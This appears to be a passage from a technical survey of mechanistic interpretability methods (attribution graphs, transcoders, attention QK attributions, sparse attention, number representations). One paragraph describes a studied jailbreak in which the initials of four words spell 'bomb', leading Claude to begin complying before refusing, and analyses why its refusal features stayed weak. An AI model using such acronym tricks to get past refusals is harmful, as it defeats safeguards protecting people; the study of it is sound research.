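Someone who only needs to know which features switch can rerun the model. For 48 interventions at one token, rerunning it took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while Li's prediction took 10.3 milliseconds.

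### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of outputs

Knowing which features will switch on or off should help predict the model's output. Li tested this on the Pythia-70M pair from layers 3 and 4, using sentence openings such as "The author near the cabinets", where the verb must agree with the first noun. Li measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

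For each intervention, Li first recorded how much this difference really changed. Li then started again from the unmodified model, added the predicted change in layer 4's features to the residual stream, and let the later layers run. The mean errors below cover the 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect:

| Change written into layer 4 | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard prediction | 0.146 |
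| Standard prediction plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| The true new feature activations | 0.269 |
| Prediction from selecting again | 0.285 |

Selecting the active features again gave the worst result, even though it predicted the features much better. Poor feature predictions can't be the main cause, because using the true activations gave a result almost as bad, and worse than assuming that nothing changed.

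The cause is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the invented example, feature 3 replaces feature 2. If their decoder vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the swap changes the reconstruction by about

$$\sqrt{0.52^2 + 0.52^2} \approx 0.74,$$

although no score moved by more than 0.10. The model's own activation may have hardly changed. If so, the reconstruction error must have changed by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. In the public TopK pairs, the features that switched typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself changed. Li's test kept the reconstruction error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the excess.

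Attribution graphs have the same omission, because their error nodes are constants. This casts doubt on the correction to the toy graph. If B switches off, the transcoder's output drops suddenly, but the neurons that B stands for may still respond weakly. That weak response would then be part of the error, and the original prediction of 2.28 could be closer to the model's true value than the corrected 2.70, even if the correction is right about the transcoder's features.

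Li's test covered one task, one pair of autoencoders and one feature at a time, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. But the effect of swapping features follows from the geometry and should occur with any dictionary whose activations jump. Selecting the active features again is therefore a good way to predict which ones will switch. Running the original model with the intervention in place is a safer way to determine the effect on the output.

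### Passing an effect through two layers

The problem gets worse when an effect passes through a second set of features. Li changed a feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, predicted the features in layer 4, converted the predicted change back into a residual-stream vector, and used that to predict the features in layer 5. The median error was 0.884 with the standard prediction and 0.999 when Li selected features again at each layer. The latter is no better than predicting no change. Using the true activations in layer 4 barely helped (0.996).

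When Li instead carried the change through both layers as a residual-stream vector and converted it into features only at the end, the error was 0.053. The gradient was therefore accurate enough to predict effects two layers away. The other predictions were inaccurate because Li converted the change into features halfway through, which discarded the change in the reconstruction error.

A chain of features may not fully explain how an effect travels. If feature A excites feature B and B excites feature C, A may also affect C through parts of the computation that no feature represents.

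This problem should affect transcoder graphs less than it affected Li's chains. Li's autoencoders represent the whole residual stream, so the layer 4 features had to capture everything the intervention had changed, including information that layer 4 only passed on. In a transcoder graph, arrows between distant layers follow the residual stream directly, and only the MLP layers' responses have to pass through features. Any part of those responses that the transcoder fails to reconstruct is still lost, and the loss can build up over several layers. That may be one reason the local replacement model predicted the effects of interventions much less accurately many layers downstream.

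### Features that others keep silent

Features that are inactive on a prompt can also affect the output if removing another feature switches them on. Suppose the toy model has a third feature, C, with a threshold of 0.5. It receives 0.9 from the token and −1.0 from A, so its total input is −0.1 and it doesn't appear in the graph. Removing A raises the input to 0.9 and switches C on. If C lowers the logit by 1 per unit of activation, the logit falls by another 0.9, which couldn't have been predicted from the graph.

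Researchers at Anthropic found a real case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say in one word which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for this reply, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. The features that activate this group respond to almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, which suggests that Claude declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect.

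Claude answers "Basketball" to the same question about Michael Jordan. The "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive on this prompt, so a standard graph of the answer leaves many of them out. The graph can show why Claude said "Basketball" rather than "Baseball", but not why Claude answered at all.

The researchers built a graph for the Michael Jordan prompt with the "can't answer" features as its target. Even an inactive feature can be a target, because the backward pass starts from its encoder vector, which doesn't depend on the prompt. In the graph, features for Michael Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which had negative arrows to the "can't answer" features.

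Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

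The same features helped explain a mistake Claude made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because Claude recognised his name without knowing his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

Suppression also occurs in image generators. In FLUX.1[schnell], *DifFRACT* found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative arrows. The feature appeared in the graph of a feature for cats, so it may keep cats out of pictures of dogs. Turning a dog into a cat required changing this feature as well as the features for dogs. Someone looking only at the features that promote the dog would have missed this one.

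### Comparing prompts to find silent features

It is hard to know which inactive features to examine, because a large transcoder has tens of millions. The Anthropic researchers narrowed the search by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the name in the prompt is known or unknown. Features that are active on only one of the two prompts are candidates. For each candidate, a researcher can then build a graph on the prompt where it is inactive, with the candidate as the target, and look for strong negative arrows.

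These arrows also help to distinguish inactive features that others suppress from those that nothing activates. A lack of activation seems to explain a jailbreak the researchers studied, in which the initials of four words spelled "bomb". Claude wrote out the word and began to comply before refusing in its next sentence. The graph couldn't show why it didn't refuse sooner. The researchers compared the prompt with a direct request, which Claude refused at once. They found two plausible refusal features whose activity on the decoded word was only about 30% and 10% of their strongest activity on the direct request. Claude had apparently not yet connected the word with the request to make something. Activating a bomb-making feature on that word could produce an immediate refusal, but only if the attention patterns were free to change.

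Contrasting prompts has several blind spots:

- Someone has to guess which contrast matters. A comparison of known and unknown names would not reveal a feature that Claude suppresses on both.
- Two prompts rarely differ in only one respect. The Jordan prompt also activates features related to basketball and fame, so a difference in activity doesn't show that a feature mattered.
- A feature may be active on both prompts but far stronger on one, as some of the "can't answer" features were. A list of features that are active on only one prompt would leave it out.

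Researchers could search without a second prompt by removing active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on. The Anthropic researchers suggested this but had not developed it. Li's margins could make such a search more systematic. On the first Pythia-70M pair, selecting again identified 83% of the features that switched on in the next layer, and 82% of its predictions were right. Li made these predictions for TopK autoencoders one layer apart, so they might be less accurate for a transcoder. Removing one feature at a time would also miss any inactive feature that two active features each suppress strongly enough to keep off alone.

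### Whether the effects of several features add up

Researchers often change several features together. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the sum of the features' separate effects predicts their combined effect in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer and token. They removed a random subset of these features, kept everything else in the activation fixed (including the reconstruction error), and measured the effect on the output. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets. Using 256 of the results, they fitted a model that gives each feature one fixed effect, and they tested its predictions on the other 128. Their measure is the share of the variation that the best model of this kind fails to explain:

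$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{1}{V}\,\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $g(S)$ is the output score when the features in $S$ remain, $V$ is the variance of that score over subsets, and $\theta_i$ is the effect of feature $i$.

Suppose two features are interchangeable, so that the score is 1 if at least one remains and 0 otherwise. The best additive model has a baseline of 0.25 and gives each feature an effect of 0.5. It predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 for the four subsets, so it is wrong by 0.25 every time. Its mean squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the score is 0.1875, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is one third.

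The median unexplained shares in real models were much smaller:

| Task | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral 7B, layer 24 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Identifying who receives something | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

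Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 cases, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

These low figures are partly due to the learned features. Ma and colleagues also split the combined contribution of the same 16 features into 16 randomly rotated vectors, and the learned features had the lower unexplained share in every case. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the unexplained share was 2.2% with the learned features and 12.0% with the random vectors. For comparing numbers in the same model, the two shares were nearly equal.

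Effects were generally less additive in earlier layers. When Mistral recalled facts, the unexplained share was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. The random vectors mostly showed the same trend, so part of the reason is probably that an early change passes through more nonlinear layers. Copying in Llama was one exception, with an unexplained share of 20% at layer 8 and 26% at layer 27. Halving the size of each removal usually made the effects more additive, which is expected if the simple description holds best close to the original state.

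Sums did much worse in a steering experiment. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features from 16 layers of Llama, each meant to improve its answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They steered the model with 1,024 combinations of these features and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions. Summing the features' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the predicted ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.587 with the true one. Including the effects of pairs of features reduced the unexplained share to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.779. The gain varied by subject, and on law questions the pairwise model ranked the combinations less accurately than the simpler one. Sums may have worked so much worse here than at a single layer because changes at early layers can alter the effects of changes at later ones.

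Even the low figures don't show that the effects of removing features one at a time can be added up. Ma and colleagues fitted each effect to many subsets, so it averages over cases with other features present or absent. With the two interchangeable features, removing either one changes nothing, so the separate effects sum to zero. Removing both lowers the score by 1, which the fitted model predicts correctly. When a graph shows parallel routes to an answer, as in the Dallas example, the test therefore has to remove both routes together as well as separately.

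## Checking whether attention carries the computation

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can contain all the right features and still leave out the step that determined the answer. It shows what the heads copied from one token to another (their OV circuits) but not why they attended to the token they copied from (their QK circuits). It also doesn't show which heads carried each edge.

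Freezing attention loses little when the MLP layers do most of the relevant computation, and Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies of that kind. On many other prompts, they found that frozen attention made their graphs essentially useless. Even in the acronym example, the word "National" barely influences "DAG" in the graph, and they suspect that its main effect is on where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain. Researchers were still freezing attention in 2026, for instance in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and in the probe graphs of Palit and colleagues.

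### Two graphs that miss the deciding step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the logit for "Sally". It correctly shows that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than any other in the passage.

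The likely mechanism is induction, which researchers had already worked out in small attention-only models. One head marks the first "Sally" as following "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to the marked token and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph could be seen as a step back from the older methods on this prompt.

The other failure occurs on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and Claude answers B. The graph traces the answer to the token "B" and to features active on the tokens after it, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

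Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seemed to be active on correct options. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but they could only guess how the features affected attention. Perhaps one head copies the letter B to the "1945" token, and a later head attends to that token because it is marked as correct. Or the model might tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together, then attend directly to the letter.

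### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a repair. It starts from the score that a head gives each token before the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the residual stream at the token that attends (the query), $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the residual stream at a token it could attend to (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix specific to the head. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If a sparse autoencoder describes both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

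$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, \mathbf{v}_j\right) + \text{terms with biases or errors}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the query's feature $i$, $b_j$ is the activation of the key's feature $j$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the features' decoder vectors. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions.

An invented example for the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally" shows how they work:

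| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next (2) | First name (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A name comes next (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "Aunt" (1) | First name (1) | 0 | 0 |
| "Aunt" (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The total score is 4.6. If the only other token has a score of 3.0, "Sally" receives an attention weight of

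$$\frac{e^{4.6}}{e^{4.6} + e^{3.0}} \approx 0.83.$$

Removing the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle lowers the attention score to 1.0 and the attention weight from 0.83 to 0.12. A graph with frozen attention would keep the weight at 0.83, so it would leave out most of the feature's effect.

The idea is older than feature graphs. *Copy Suppression* (2023) split the score of a single head into contributions from earlier layers and heads. It also split the difference between the scores of two tokens:

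$$\Delta s = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,(\mathbf{x}_{k_1} - \mathbf{x}_{k_2}).$$

This difference is often better to explain, because raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change how the head divides its attention between the two tokens.

### Assigning edges to heads

QK attributions are useful only for the heads that matter to the graph, and a model has many heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which divide each edge among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

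$$\sum_{h} \alpha^{h}_{p_s \to p_t}\; (a_t \mathbf{v}_t)^{\top}\, OV^{h}\, (a_s \mathbf{v}_s),$$

where $OV^{h}$ is the matrix for what head $h$ copies and $\alpha^{h}_{p_s \to p_t}$ is its attention weight. Each term is one head's loading. In the earlier example of a "Dallas" feature with two heads, the graph showed only a total weight of 0.5. Head loadings would separate the 0.7 from the first head and the −0.2 from the second.

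This calculation is impractical for transcoder features that are many layers apart, because influence can pass through many different chains of heads. If each layer has 32 heads and a path can also skip the layer, there are $33^{10}$ paths through ten layers, or about 1.5 quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads can then contribute to an edge in parallel, but no path within it passes through more than one head.

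### What the repair found

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the output. Their QK attributions suggested that these heads combined two rules, attending to any name and attending to the names of aunts and uncles. A different set of heads had moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". In those heads, features for first names on the query side interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

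To test this account, the researchers took the heads with high loadings and scaled the feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy the same information. When the researchers removed the feature from these circuits, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature affects the answer by directing attention, which a test of the whole feature could not have shown.

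The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer compensates by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads.

Removing a single head is harder to interpret when later heads compensate for the loss. Suppose one head adds 2 to a logit, and a later head adds 1.5 only if the first is removed. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 0.5 if the later head can respond, and by 2 if its attention is frozen. The smaller number measures how much the model depends on the head, and the larger one measures how much the head contributed to the original answer. Checking a graph of the original answer requires the larger number, and the smaller one does not show that the graph's edge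 is wrong.

For the multiple-choice question, the researchers used the repair to find heads with a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. They suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, on the key side of the attention calculation, and in some runs also injected them on the tokens of option A or C. Claude's answer changed with these features, as expected from this mechanism.

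However, the repair explains only why the model attended to 1945 once 1945 was marked as correct, not how the model marked it. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

### Same features, different heads

The repair also revealed an unexpected mechanism. The researchers asked Claude whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In the graph for yellow, features on "banana" activated a feature for plausible properties, which led to "Yes". In the graph for red, they activated a feature for statements that don't fit together, which led to "No". The features on "banana" differed somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

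Different sets of attention heads carried the edge in the yellow and red cases. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the scores of the yellow-case heads and lowered those of the red-case heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", even at moderate strengths. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 equals 23.

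The researchers expected Claude to work out the right colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence that it does. They couldn't have tested this using a graph with frozen attention, because the comparison takes place inside the QK circuits.

Labels for heads need the same caution as labels for features. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of the multiple-choice heads across a broad range of text, and none of the examples with the strongest activity was a multiple-choice question. The head also worked on sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that it attends to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they can't yet describe this precisely enough to test it.

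Attributions on individual examples can also miss a limit on what a head does. For another head, they suggested a rule covering the years 1000 to 1999, which Claude reads as a "1" followed by three digits. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

### What the repair gives up

The main drawback of the repair is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear. When the graph uses autoencoder features instead of transcoder features, the strength of a link again depends on which MLP neurons are active on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the specific input.

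They had tried keeping transcoders and adding either sparse autoencoders for the outputs of attention layers or a kind of transcoder that works across tokens. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Researchers therefore have to choose between a graph that describes MLP layers more generally and one that can explain attention.

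QK attributions can also produce very long lists. If each token has 100 active features, a single pair of tokens has 10,000 feature pairs per head. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. That information isn't in the residual stream, so no feature represents it. In the induction example, position might matter if the passage contained several names with titles, but Kamath and colleagues left this for later work.

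### Competition between tokens

QK attributions explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose a head gives token A a score of 8, token B a score of 4 and a filler token a score of 0. A receives 98% of the attention and B receives 2%. In a prompt without A, B receives 98%. B's score is 4 in both prompts and has the same explanation, so that explanation can't account for the change in B's attention weight.

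An attention head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues had studied only one pair of tokens at a time, and they note that this approach would miss any such rule. Scores are available for every token, including negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes the competition by differentiating through the softmax. Let $g_j$ be what the head would contribute to some target if it attended only to token $j$, and let $S = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ be what it does contribute. The effect of a small change in the score of token $j$ simplifies to

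$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(g_j - S).$$

Raising a token's score therefore helps the target only if that token contributes more than the head's current average.

This is an improvement for small changes, but it can fail badly for large ones. In the example, let A contribute 1 and the other tokens 0. A's attention weight is 0.982, so the derivative for A is $0.982 \times (1 - 0.982)$, or about 0.018. Lowering A's score from 8 to 0 should therefore reduce the contribution by about 0.14, but the true reduction is 0.96 because most of the attention moves to B. The derivative is small because A's score is so far ahead that a slight change in it barely changes A's weight.

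### Replacing attention with sparse units

Kamath and colleagues explain the model's own heads, which may be the wrong units. Just as a neuron can respond to unrelated things, a head can perform several functions, and one function can be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained attention features that could each use any combination of heads in a layer, and others that could each use only one head. At the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. This suggests that some functions are spread across heads, although Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model where a behaviour was hard to interpret in any single head but clear in several together.

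Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is the attention-layer counterpart of an MLP transcoder. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa to predict an attention layer's output using thousands of small heads, each of which writes in a single direction.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active per token |
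|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to several original heads. In 24 automated comparisons of interpretability on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads did better than autoencoder features in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15.

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B moved information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

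Lorsa simplifies what the heads copy much more than where they attend. Its heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128, and each circuit has as many dimensions as an original head's. Performance fell significantly when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to build attention patterns from pairs of single directions, so some patterns may have no explanation as a short list of feature pairs. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. Early attempts to find pairs in which one head's output directs another's attention failed, although induction depends on such pairs.

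Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders. Its developers, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, call these combinations complete replacement models. In the public version for Qwen3 1.7B, the Lorsa dictionary for the first layer has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token. For each Lorsa node, the interface lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, both singly and in pairs. The graph therefore includes attention, but Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so its account of where a head attends and why is a hypothesis about the original model. That hypothesis needs testing on the original model's attention heads, just as a transcoder feature needs testing on the original model's MLP layers.

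### Training the model to attend to less

A different solution is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every connection between two tokens in each attention head and trains the model to close as many gates as possible without losing much accuracy. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

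| Measure in GPT-2 | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | 3.48 | About 3.50 |
| Heads that explain 90% of a copying task | 61 | 9 |
| Heads that carry 80% of the influence from "large" to "small" | More than 40 | 5 |

The last row comes from a graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", built with a cross-layer transcoder. Over ten such graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Identifying which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours.

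The graphs are simpler because they describe a different model. A graph of the sparse GPT-2 can be faithful to that model and still misdescribe the original, since similar accuracy doesn't show that the two use the same mechanism. The antonym case gives some reason for caution. In Claude, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead of "large". In the sparse GPT-2, the "opposite" features mainly affected the keys. Draye and colleagues say their result agrees with the one for Claude, but it seems to agree only in part. Sparse attention also doesn't remove the competition between tokens, because the gates apply after the softmax has normalized all the scores.

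This approach suits someone who can choose which model to deploy. The sparse version provides only hypotheses for explaining an existing model's behaviour.

### Looking for the signals that heads read

Researchers can also study a head's queries and keys without any dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect keys that match a query in one property and keys that don't, while holding other properties constant. They then subtract one average product from the other:

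$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top} \mid \text{no match}].$$

Everything unrelated to the property cancels, and the main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the queries and keys represent it.

In a small attention head trained on data with two known properties, the method found the right number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. Exchanging the two properties between a pair of keys moved all the attention from one token to the other, while exchanging random directions had a much smaller effect. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the method did not recover them correctly. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, where it can show how much of an attention score the known properties leave unexplained. Researchers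 have to think of each property before they can test it, so the method is better for testing a suspected mechanism than for finding an unknown one.

Researchers who know which signal a head reads can look for the component that wrote it. Luger and colleagues did this for a head that puzzlingly attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". The strongest pair in the QK attributions was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia. An earlier head had copied the Zambia feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, so the word "a" itself was irrelevant.

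Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits other evidence that this head attends to places that don't belong together. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. So the mismatch between countries matters, but it doesn't explain why the weight for Ivory Coast was so high.

### Signs that a graph has this problem

The plainest sign is a direct edge from an earlier token to the same token as output, as with "Sally" and "B". Such an edge shows that the model copied something but not how it chose what to copy. Other signs are less obvious:

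- The prompt offers several candidates of the same kind, such as names or answer options, and the graph contains a path from the chosen one but nothing that rules out the others.
- Changing a word in the prompt changes the answer, although the word has little influence in the graph.
- Two prompts lead to opposite answers, but the features that feed the deciding node are nearly the same, as in the banana example.

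To check whether attention carries the computation, an experimenter can make the same intervention twice in the original model, once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. In the invented "Aunt Sally" example, removing the feature for the name of an aunt or uncle leaves the attention weight at 0.83 in the first run and lowers it to 0.12 in the second. If the answer changes only in the second run, the feature acts by directing attention, and the next step is to examine the QK attributions of the heads that carry the edge. If the runs give similar answers, attention may still matter, because other heads can compensate when they are free to respond. Repeating the second run with only the suspected heads free would help rule out such compensation.

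## Checking other prompts and other dictionaries

An attribution graph records a single run of the model. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model computed 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes x + y for any two numbers. To make a claim about addition in general, a researcher has to show that the same mechanism operates on other sums. The mechanism also shouldn't depend on the dictionary, since a second dictionary trained on the same model may divide the computation into different features.

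### From one sum to all sums

Ameisen and colleagues examined more than one run in their study of addition. Their graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel routes. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and one of their features is active for sums of about 92. The answer, 95, is consistent with both the last digit and the estimate.

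They charted each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and also computed the virtual weights between features that were active on at least ten of these sums. Most of the links made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup feature for 6 + 9, which appears in the graph for 36 + 59, and from one for 7 + 8, which doesn't appear there because it plays no part in that sum.

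This is close to a best case because most tasks have more possible inputs. Even here, the virtual weights describe only the replacement model and omit any information that attention moves between tokens.

### Lookup tables or a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same 10,000 sums in three other models and reached a different description. They started from the residual stream instead of from features, and found that the models place each number $a$ on a generalised helix:

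$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ sets the directions in the residual stream. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others place the number on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10.

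The models then add numbers by adding angles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 is the position of 95. If the period-100 result is slightly off, it still narrows the answer to a few candidates. The period-10 result shows that the answer must end in 5, which leaves 95.

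To test whether the models use the helix, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem and replaced the residual stream at the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for the new number. At the best layer, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the new number's real activations. The helix has nine coordinates, but using the nine directions along which the activations vary most gave a rise of only 6.13.

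However, the helix did worse than those nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it is not a complete account of numbers.

The two descriptions agree on much of the information the model uses, since in both it combines the last digit with a rough size. Ameisen and colleagues consider them complementary, and describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. But some important features in their graphs, such as those for answers that start with particular digits, don't correspond to any of the circles. The accounts also conflict, because Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model uses many partial heuristics instead of one coherent procedure, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a single algorithm.

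Some of the conflict may come from the transcoder. Adding angles requires multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A transcoder feature can't multiply two inputs, because it only adds them and applies a threshold. Many features together can approximate the product if each covers part of the range, such as one pair of last digits. A graph would therefore probably show a lookup table even if the model rotated its helices smoothly. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons also apply a nonlinearity to a sum, so the lookup step may be real. The two groups studied different models, and neither result refutes the other.

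More generally, Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not the arrangement of that information. The transcoder may therefore match the model on every prompt while hiding a pattern that connects the prompts.

### Counting characters in a line

In a later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found both features and geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They investigated how the model predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

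Their attribution graph contained features for the current character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A wider search found ten such features, with two active for most counts.

The same information also lies on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. In those dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. Reconstructing the residual stream from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature. Each feature thus marks a place on the curve, and the activity of the nearest two or three gives the position between them.

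Changing the model's position within the six dimensions was enough to change whether it started a new line. A later step is also simpler to describe geometrically than in terms of features, where it is a large table of interactions. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset, which makes them respond when the end of the line is near.

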